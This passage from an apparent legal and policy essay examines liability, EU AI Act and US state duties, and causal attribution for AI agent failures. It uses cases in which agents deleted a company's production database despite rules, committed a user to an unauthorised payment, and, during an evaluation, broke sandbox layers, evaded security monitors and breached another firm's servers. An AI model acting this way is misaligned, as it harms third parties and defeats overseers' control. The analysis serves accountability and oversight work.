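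The doctrine would also need a definition of "the activity". Activities in common use normally fall outside it, so testing attack-capable models without safeguards is a much better candidate than asking an agent to tidy photographs. *Vision into Action*, a set of recommendations from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, attaches strict liability to development, while Porcaro attaches it to testing and use. Under Porcaro's version, PocketOS would count as a user and could owe its own customers the full loss, even if it had followed all the advice it received. Blycha and colleagues worry that without better ways to trace what agents do, companies couldn't manage or insure against this liability and would stop using agents. That worry seems justified for a small company like PocketOS, but less so for a developer that can afford to build its own attack models.

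### Dividing liability by who planned what

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, takes nearly the opposite approach and asks courts to look closely at how a person and an agent worked together. The central question is where the work departed from what the person had authorised. Yao sorts interactions into three types and matches them to existing law:

| Interaction | Who controls what | Existing law that Yao applies |
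|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The person controls each step | Product defects and failure to warn |
| Collaborative planning | The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps, or the agent recommends and the person carries it out | The control test for independent contractors, professional malpractice, negligent misrepresentation |
| Autonomous drift | The agent changes its own subgoals or calls tools without checking with the person | The rule on employees who leave their work for their own purposes ("frolic and detour"), and strict product liability |

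One of Yao's examples comes from a New York Times report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, and he eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. Heyneman had authorised the agent to arrange access, and a court could read that instruction as covering the sponsorship or as excluding it. Yao would ask whether the sponsorship was part of a plan he shared, or something the agent chose without asking him.

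An employer usually isn't liable for an employee's frolic, but the injured person can sue the employee. An AI agent has no money, so if a court finds drift, the injured person would instead sue the developer under product liability law. That result is sensible in the Davos case if the product gave Heyneman no way to approve a payment first.

The photo company's case is a harder test. Its agent deleted customers' accounts without checking with the employee because an engineer at the company had set the tool to "allow". From the conversation alone, this would look like drift, and the agent's maker would seem to be at fault, even though the company had switched the safeguard off. Yao wants courts to use the interaction log as their main evidence, so the log would need to include the permission settings and who changed them.

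The approach is also of little help when the injured party never dealt with the agent. Hugging Face gave OpenAI's agents no instructions, and OpenAI was both their developer and their user, so dividing responsibility between developer and user makes no difference. In the PocketOS case, the log would contain the deletion command but not Railway's decision to carry out such commands immediately. Yao focuses on the exchange between person and agent so that courts need not trace every technical cause, but this leaves out causes such as the host's design.

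Yao would also hold developers to a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which an agent should verify its constraints, disclose its uncertainty, check its plans while running and keep usable logs. An agent that met this standard would have found out whether production used PocketOS's volume before deleting anything. But PocketOS's agent had two developers. Anthropic could have trained the model to check, and Anysphere could have made Cursor block the command until someone had checked. Under the component parts rule, the claim would go first against Anysphere, which sold the finished product. It would extend to Anthropic only if the model was itself defective or Anthropic had helped design Cursor around it.

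## AI law: duties attached to models, systems and roles

Regulatory duties apply before anyone suffers a loss, so a company has to know in advance whether it makes or uses something the law covers. The definitions in the EU's AI Act work reasonably well for a coding agent like the one at PocketOS, but badly for a research model that gets out of a laboratory.

### What the Act counts as AI

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's published text, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as decisions or content, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The Act separately regulates general-purpose AI models. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of tasks, and can be built into many systems.

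According to recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For an agent, the harness supplies those components, so Claude is a model in the Act's terms and Claude Code is a system.

The Act doesn't define "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system, because it usually has an interface, so the rules for both models and systems apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents under EU Law* that an agent built on another firm's model therefore creates "two distinct regulatory objects", which may belong to different companies with different duties.

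Models and systems are not completely separate, because what a model can do once someone connects it to tools may change the duties of the company that trained it. Some general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate others. Under the Act, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in such a designation.

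The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-private purposes. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so the invented photo company would be both a provider and a deployer.

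Most duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the Council of the EU approved in June 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

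### How a company's role can change

Under *Article 25* of the EU AI Act, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built if the firm puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a purpose that makes it high-risk.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a study for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant and builds a tool on it to filter job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without changing the assistant, because its role depends on the new purpose. He is less sure that a company becomes a provider when its personnel staff use the same assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates but still rank them by hand. If that use were enough, many ordinary employers would become providers.

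The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. Since the summer's amendments, this explicitly includes disclosing known limitations and failure modes, where relevant. The original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A clause in the terms of use might be enough, although Schnurr notes that the form of such a restriction still needs clarifying.

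Article 25 also requires anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access the provider needs. The amendments added models to that list. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

### PocketOS part by part

PocketOS's agent was a long way from any of the high-risk uses. If the company and its customers had been in the EU, the Act would have divided the set-up like this:

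| Part | Category | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General-purpose AI model, probably with systemic risk; Anthropic is the provider | Documentation for firms that build on it, risk assessment, security, incident reports |
| Cursor | AI system; Anysphere is the provider | Transparency rules, where they apply |
| PocketOS | Deployer of Cursor | Very few, because the use was not high-risk |
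| Railway's API and database | Outside the Act | None |

Railway's API does not perform inference, so it falls outside the EU AI Act. However, European product liability law can treat a cloud service as a component of someone else's product.

The AI Act's heaviest duties in this case fall on Anthropic, the firm furthest from the token and the backups. For coding agents, Nannini and colleagues list the AI Act's transparency rules and the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on product security that applies where the code ends up in products with digital elements. Neither would obviously have kept a powerful token away from the agent. The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement might have helped, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Nannini and colleagues reason that for agents this requirement must involve limiting privileges outside the generative model.

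Even if Cursor had been high-risk, the duty to make a written agreement would have been hard to apply to Railway. That duty is between the system's provider, here Anysphere, and a supplier whose service is "used or integrated" in the system. PocketOS, not Anysphere, had chosen Railway, and the agent reached Railway's API with a token it found. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes real supply chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's roles. This supply chain was fairly simple, but Railway, whose software deleted the data, still had no role under the Act.

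### Would anyone have had to report the deletion?

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

- a person's death or "serious harm to a person's health";
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of how critical infrastructure is run;
- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights";
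- "serious harm to property or the environment".

Two duties use this definition. Under *Article 73*, as the European Commission publishes it, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to national authorities once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but the limit is ten days for a death and two days for a critical infrastructure failure. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider also may not alter the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

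Cursor wasn't a high-risk system, so Anysphere would not have had to report the incident under Article 73. The Future of Life Institute's text of *Article 73* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, but the article will have little to apply to until December 2027, when the rules that make a system high-risk start applying. Its ban on altering evidence binds only the provider, so Railway could have rewritten its API the next morning without violating the ban.

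The other duty is in *Article 55*, as the Future of Life Institute publishes it. The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report relevant information about them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. This duty has existed since August 2025, so it could have applied to Anthropic in April 2026 if the deletion was a serious incident.

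The PocketOS data loss probably wasn't a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act. Nobody was hurt, and a car rental firm's bookings are not critical infrastructure. "Property" in the Act's definition might include data, but this isn't explicit, and the new Product Liability Directive lists the two separately. Railway also recovered the data within days, which makes the harm look less serious. The best argument for reporting the loss concerns fundamental rights. The bookings contained customers' personal data, which EU data protection law requires companies to keep secure and available. If PocketOS broke that obligation, the agent's action could be said to have led to the infringement, at least indirectly. But this reading would make many ordinary data losses involving an AI tool serious incidents, which seems broader than lawmakers intended.

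Official guidance doesn't settle the point for models. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), republished by an Italian banking-law site, explains the reporting duty for high-risk systems but expressly leaves out reports on models with systemic risk. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has issued a template for those reports and made clear that filing one isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

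A provider also has to find out that an incident has happened. Anthropic's logs would probably not have shown that a business had lost its bookings, so Anthropic would have learned of the loss from Crane's article.

### A model that never reached the market

The facts of the Hugging Face breach would more easily justify a report, since agents broke into a company's production servers and took private data. But OpenAI never meant to release IM1, the internal research model that did most of the damage. The Next Web pointed out that the duties in Article 55 apply once a company places a model on the market, so Europe's reporting rule may not cover IM1.

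Several parts of the Act support that argument. A provider is someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If IM1 falls under that exclusion, it isn't a general-purpose model under the Act, so it can't be one with systemic risk. Schnurr explains two further exemptions in Article 2, one for systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and one for research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service.

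The gap is narrower because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the breach. If OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU in July, it was the model's provider and owed the duties in Article 55. It would also have had a weaker claim to the testing exemption, which covers activity before a model is on the market. OpenAI could reply that the version in the test, with its safeguards reduced, was not the one it sold. But Article 55 itself requires providers to carry out adversarial testing of their models, and it would be odd if the Act required a test but did not apply to a serious incident during it.

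The arguments are weaker for IM1. The exclusion refers to research "before" a model is placed on the market, and one could argue that this doesn't cover a model with no planned release. But OpenAI would still have to be the model's provider, which by definition requires a release or putting a system into service. Recital 97 supports the Commission more strongly. Under it, duties for models shouldn't apply to a company's purely internal use of its own model if certain conditions are met, including that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. This suggests that lawmakers wanted the most powerful models covered even inside the company. Still, a recital can only guide how an article is interpreted, and the article excludes research models.

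The testing exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI's agents did end up there, but nobody had planned to test them on Hugging Face, so the definition fits the breach poorly.

### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission is nonetheless looking into the case. On 9 October 2026 its scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting about models that had escaped control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had commented publicly on the breach in July. Five days after the meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, announced in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies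 monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

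Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the legal dispute that Euronews reported. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

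The comparison works better for reporting than for prevention. A duty to report an escape can sensibly begin with the escape. But a duty to contain a model is useful only before the model escapes, when the official says the Commission won't enforce. If the Act began to apply only on 11 July, when agents entered Hugging Face's production servers, it is hard to say which rule OpenAI's staff broke by letting the evaluation continue on 27 June.

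People familiar with the matter have since told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Article 55 gives this some support, since it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models, which includes work before release, as well as from their sale or use. But the duty still applies to models that the company has placed on the market or at least intends to, so it covers GPT-5.6 Sol much better than IM1.

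Virkkunen had said earlier, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. A company that does not plan to place a model on that market could argue that the requirement does not apply.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, though Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that it might do so against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their yearly sales. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since 10 August sets out how the Commission gains access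 to a model, appoints outside experts and hears a company's objections. The safest case against OpenAI would probably concern GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the smaller part.

### When a new tool makes a new system

IM1 shows how the Act depends on the moment of release. This also causes trouble later, because an agent can acquire new abilities after its provider has had it assessed. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on sale. If someone then makes a substantial modification to the system, it needs a new assessment, and whoever made the change becomes its provider.

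Under Article 3(23), the change must be "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed.

A provider might assess a recruitment agent with two tools, an applicant database and a calendar. An employer then asks the agent to find the most reliable candidates, and it discovers a public people-search service, connects to it and starts ranking candidates partly by what it finds. If an engineer had added the service, it would be fairly easy to decide whether the change was substantial. Schnurr suggests that guidance should list external tools, scaffolding and revised system prompts among the changes that may alter a system's risks. A change would tend to be substantial if it created new or greater risks, or significantly affected performance or bias, so adding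 the people-search service would probably qualify.

When the agent picks the tool, it is less clear that the system has changed, since arguably it has only done what it was designed to do. Article 43(4) of the Act partly addresses this for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment are not substantial modifications. A provider might therefore describe a class of permitted tools in advance, such as read-only sources of professional qualifications, and let the agent choose within it. "Any tool the agent finds useful" would be a poor description, because no one could assess the risks of tools that nobody had identified.

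Nannini and colleagues are stricter. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They say a provider's basic task is to list all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. By that reasoning, the recruitment agent's provider fell short even before the agent found the search service, because it was selling a system whose connections it couldn't list. This rule is clear, but it might exclude most agents that can freely browse the web from high-risk uses.

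Gardhouse and colleagues think the difficulty lies in the Act's assumptions that a system's boundaries are fixed at deployment and that its risks stay fairly stable, which they call "brittle" for agents. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Nobody had modified it in the Act's sense. The results differed because different people were talking to it, and a rule about modifications would not cover that, however broadly the Commission read it. Gardhouse and colleagues would put more weight on continuing supervision by regulators.

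Schnurr raises a related problem with chains of systems. In his example, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second to set the ward's alarm thresholds from those scores. The first system's provider releases a routine update that improves its accuracy. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. No single change is substantial, but the combination is riskier than before.

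Schnurr still wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, so that fear of paperwork doesn't discourage improvements. To prevent abuse of this exclusion, he proposes checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. CERRE's project had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from the exclusion, though Schnurr is solely responsible for his conclusions.

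None of the three works fully answers who becomes the provider when the agent makes the change. Article 25 transfers the role to a "distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party", and an agent is none of these. Schnurr says that the rule on changed purposes is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks for guidance. A sensible default would be for the existing provider to keep the role. If an agent adopts a tool on its own, the company that designed it to do so would remain the provider. But if the employer switched on a setting that the provider had told it to leave off, the employer has made the change.

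The dispute is mostly theoretical for now, because the definition of a substantial modification refers to a conformity assessment, and no high-risk system needs one under the Act before December 2027. Even after that date, the question wouldn't arise for a coding agent that picks up a stray token, as PocketOS's did.

### California and New York

Two American states attach duties to the model and its developer, which avoids the question of where a system begins. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", which is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Harness makers, deployers and hosts have no duties under it unless they also train such models.

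A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition has four branches:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about, meaning broadly more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
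- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last branch applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Read literally, that exception wouldn't cover OpenAI's agents, even though they were in the middle of an evaluation, because ExploitGym tests whether a model can attack software and wasn't designed to elicit deception of OpenAI's own monitoring. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks, which looks like the conduct this branch describes. It is harder to tell whether that evasion showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. A prosecutor would point to the agents' skill at breaking into real systems,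 and OpenAI would answer that the actual damage was far below the threshold.

No other branch applies because nobody was hurt. The California Attorney General's complaint has no separate claim under SB 53, although its unfair competition claim can be based on violations of other laws.

SB 53 handles internal models better than the AI Act does. Its duty to report incidents doesn't depend on a model's release, so it could cover IM1 if OpenAI used enough computing power to train it. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But SB 53 sets a much higher threshold of harm than the AI Act does.

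Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers do not yet have to report to New York under it.

| | AI Act, Article 55 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Developer of a frontier model | Large developer of a frontier model |
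| Must the model be on the market? | Yes, on the usual reading | No | No |
| Can damage to property be enough? | Yes, if serious | Only above $1 billion | Only above $1 billion |
| Exception for evaluations | None in the definition; research before release is exempt | For deception that the test was designed to elicit | Follows California's |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
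| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, defined a "safety incident" in a way better suited to agents. The definition could include a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which describes both the attack on Hugging Face and the deletion at PocketOS. But the behaviour also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack might have met that condition, but the loss of a weekend of car rentals in the PocketOS case would not have.

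## Whether a failure can be traced to one part

People who blame the model for an agent's failure assume that the model's effect can be separated from the effects of everything around it. Those who blame the company assume the same about safeguards, while accident investigators expect several parts to have contributed. Tracing the failure to one part matters less under product liability law, which lets an injured family claim its whole loss from any one liable firm, and under the AI Act, whose duties apply before anything fails.

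### Replacing one part at a time

The standard way to isolate a cause is counterfactual replacement. An investigator swaps one part of the failed deployment, keeps the rest the same and runs it again. If the harm becomes much rarer, that part made a difference. Hu and colleagues formalise this by defining a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm as things stood, minus its probability with that party's decisions removed or neutralised. They call this a "theoretical anchor", which evidence can approximate but nobody observes directly.

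Because a model's output varies between runs, the investigator has to compare failure rates. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong records in 20% of runs, and an engineer tries a new model ten times without a wrong deletion. That proves little, because the old model would also have had about a one in nine chance of ten clean runs. It takes 14 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 if the original failure rate was 1%.

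The investigator also has to choose a substitute. Replacing the photo company's model with one that always asks before deleting would make the model look decisive, while replacing it with another of the same generation might produce the same bad condition and make the model look irrelevant. Wang and colleagues' finding that the choice of model mattered little depends partly on which models they compared. Removing the model altogether doesn't help, because an agent without a model does nothing, so every failure would be attributed to the model. Hu and colleagues ask for a replacement that preserves the part's role, but that requirement doesn't settle how careful the substitute should be.

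Keeping everything else the same is hard when the parts respond to each other. In the Hugging Face breach, a single agent started the main message board, but removing it might have changed little, since many other agents were stuck on impossible tasks and probing the same package service. OpenAI describes a clearer case on 9 July, when one agent broke through a layer of its sandbox and a second did the same independently that night. When agents duplicate each other, each one's contribution is near zero under the test, even though together they did all the damage. OpenAI's contribution comes out very large because it ran all of them.

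Sometimes the part is no longer available for testing. The METR and Redwood Research investigators spent six days at OpenAI but could not run IM1, the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. Cutting off access to the model was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most direct experiment. The 95% figure can't replace that experiment because it is only IM1's share of the agents involved. Calculating each model's rate of involvement would require knowing how many agents OpenAI launched with each model and how long it let them run.

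### Shares that add up to 190%

Even with unlimited reruns, the results can be awkward to interpret. Suppose a company's agent clears out old records. Its risky model outputs a wrong deletion command in 20% of runs, whereas a more careful model would do so in 1%. The company's unguarded backend carries out every command at once, whereas a guarded one would stop 95% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 runs, the expected numbers of harmful deletions are:

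| | Unguarded backend | Guarded backend |
|---|---|---|
| Risky model | 2,000 | 100 |
| Careful model | 100 | 5 |

Replacing only the model prevents 1,900 of the company's 2,000 deletions, or 95%, and so does replacing only the backend. These figures add up to 190% because most of the deletions needed both a wrong command and a backend that would carry it out, so both calculations count them. The model company and the hosting company could each truthfully say that improving the other's part would have prevented 95% of the harm.

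One way to divide the effect is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of a group among its members. It averages each part's effect over every order in which someone could replace the parts:

- If the model goes first, the new model prevents 1,900 deletions and the new backend prevents another 95.
- If the backend goes first, it prevents 1,900 and the new model prevents another 95.

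Each part averages 997.5 deletions, half of the 1,995 that the two changes prevent together. Under this method, the shares always add up to the total, and a part that makes no difference has a share of zero.

The result still depends on the substitutes, so a supplier gets less of the blame if its competitors are nearly as bad. If the best available model would give a wrong command in 10% of runs instead of 1%, replacing the model first would prevent only 1,000 deletions, and replacing it second would prevent 50. The model's share of the blame would fall from 50% to 27%, even though the model the company used would be exactly as risky as before.

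The shares also depend on how the parts are counted. At the photo company, an investigator might list five parts: the model's "test" condition, the "allow" rule, the administrator's token, the tool without a limit and the missing grace period. If changing any one of them would have saved the photographs, each gets one fifth. The photo company then gets three fifths, because the rule, the token and the tool were its own. If the investigator instead treats each company as a single part, the photo company, the model company and the hosting firm get one third each. The method can't be used to choose between these system boundaries, because the parts must be listed before it is applied. Testing all 32 combinations of the five parts 299 times each would also take nearly 10,000 runs.

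A party that caused half of the effect needn't bear half of the responsibility, either. Hu and colleagues try to derive responsibility from causation by counting a party's contribution only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The parties' shares, plus a remainder for institutions that could have closed the gap (for example through standards or monitoring), must then add up to 100%. This rules out a total of 190%, but their conditions don't fix the size of the remainder. If both firms in the example could have foreseen the deletions, the conditions would allow 50% each with no remainder, or 30% each with 40% for the institutions. Somebody would have to choose between such splits on grounds other than the causal evidence.

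### OpenAI's test of its own harness

OpenAI has run one replacement experiment on the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach. After the incident, it built an evaluation of how readily a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task. It compared the lightweight, generic system prompts it uses for research models with the harness and system prompt of a commercial product. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the propensity "can drop" to less than 1% of the baseline with the commercial setup.

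OpenAI hasn't disclosed which model it tested, how many runs it made or what the baseline rate was. IM1 seems unlikely, since the company locked away its weights within days of discovering the breach. The technical report calls the product ChatGPT in one passage and Codex, the programming agent, in another. "Can drop" may also describe the best result rather than the average. If the baseline was 10%, a hundredfold drop would bring it to 0.1%, and OpenAI would need about 3,000 runs without an attack to be reasonably confident that the rate was that low.

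The experiment also changed the harness and the system prompt at the same time, so the fall might come from software that restricts the agent or from instructions to stay within bounds. The difference matters because an agent can break written rules. PocketOS's agent deleted the database despite written rules against destructive commands.

Still, a hundredfold drop would be hard to explain if only the model's disposition mattered. The drop supports those who blame the company, because OpenAI already had these safeguards and didn't use them in the test. OpenAI lists the missing safeguards as a factor "aside from misalignment". OpenAI could not have kept its cyber filters on, because they would have blocked ExploitGym, but a prompt about staying within bounds wouldn't obviously have distorted the measurement.

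OpenAI also tested auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before the harness runs them. On recorded runs from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This is weaker evidence than a rerun, because a blocked agent may try another route, as these agents repeatedly did. Auto-review also makes it harder to credit the harness rather than the model, since the safeguard is itself a model.

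Those who blame the model can reply that the agents already had a rule. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told them to use only the intended vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents tried to get around the rule anyway. Nobody has published the other half of the experiment either, a run with the same bare harness and a different model in place of IM1. In the closest test, by the UK AI Security Institute, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action. If ExploitGym produced a similar result, replacing IM1 would also have removed most of the harm, and the breach would closely resemble the example with 2,000 deletions.

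An investigator could also keep the model and the harness and change the tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, so the investigator could rerun the evaluation with only solvable tasks.

When many agents are running, making each one a hundred times less likely to attack can reduce the chance of a breach by much less than a hundredfold. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. If it launched 20,000 and each had a 1% chance of attacking something, about 200 would attack. After a hundredfold reduction, the expected number would be two, but if the agents acted independently, the chance of at least one attack would still be 86%. Having fewer attackers would help, because the agents at OpenAI pooled their work and achieved things that probably none of them could have done alone. But a single agent found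 the exposed credentials that gave the others a way to start.

### Software that names the faulty step

Researchers have tried to automate a narrower task in multi-agent systems, where several agents work on one job, often with separate roles such as planning and checking. The task, called failure attribution, is to read the transcript of a failed run and name the agent and the step that caused the failure.

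*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al.), one of two 2025 studies that shaped this work, sorts failures into 14 types in three categories: system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Its human annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scheme classifies failures by kind and doesn't identify the responsible agent or step, so it has no accuracy score for tracing failures to either.

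Zhang and colleagues, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested methods for identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than guessing.

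Accuracy has improved since then. Later in 2025, West and colleagues, in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, reported finding the right step in 47.5% of the benchmark's automatically generated systems and 29.3% of its hand-built ones. Their method does counterfactual replacement without an actual rerun: a model proposes a correction to one step and predicts whether the run would then have succeeded. Another method, AgenTracer, trains a small model on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). That paper tests on 184 failed runs produced with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models would presumably diagnose failures better, but the failures are now also longer and more complicated.

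Two papers from 2026 show that the question is ambiguous, because they define the failure step differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark, defines it as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. *DCFA* (2026), which proposes a new method, looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. In the PocketOS case, the failure step under the first definition is probably the deletion command, because the agent could have stopped at any point before it. Under the second, it could be an earlier step, where the agent settled on deleting a volume to fix a credential mismatch. The point at which failure becomes unavoidable also depends on the backend, as Railway's 48-hour delay shows.

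Measures of accuracy vary too. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) separates step accuracy from the coarser agent accuracy, which gives credit for identifying the right agent even when the step is wrong. If only one agent was running, as seems to have been the case at PocketOS, agent accuracy is always 100%, so it is useless for judging how well the failure was traced.

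*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that a failed run may contain several agent–step pairs that pass the counterfactual test. A benchmark that accepts only one answer per run would then mark some valid answers wrong. At least one newer benchmark seems to address this by allowing for several perspectives, judging by its title, which appears in the references of *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field.

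A more basic limit is that these methods can only attribute a failure to an agent and a step. They couldn't have identified the lack of a delay in Railway's API or the excessive breadth of PocketOS's token, because neither is a step in the transcript. The methods are useful to an engineer who has already decided to look inside the run, but they can't show that the run was the right place to look.

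The investigation at OpenAI dealt with a real failure, and the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens. *DCFA* reports that existing methods do worse on long transcripts. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credit. These agents made errors that took some time to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators had no evidence that it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They say the investigation would have been impossible in the time they had without the agents' help.

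### The records a rerun would need

Hu and colleagues suggest approximating a party's contribution from execution traces, records of tool use and permissions, replays, and experiments that remove one part at a time. Ezell and colleagues' list of evidence for investigators covers much of the same material. A full rerun needs more than a transcript, and different parties usually hold the pieces:

| What a rerun needs | Who usually holds it | What happened after the Hugging Face breach |
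|---|---|---|
| The same model version and settings | The model company | OpenAI locked IM1 away |
| The harness, instructions and permissions | The company running the agent | OpenAI held them; the investigators described the instructions in general terms |
| A complete, timed transcript | The company running the agent, and in part the model company | OpenAI supplied about 1,300; most had small gaps, and none gave times for individual actions |
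| The tools and backends as they were | Whoever hosts them | OpenAI removed the package service from its sandboxes; Hugging Face controls its own servers |

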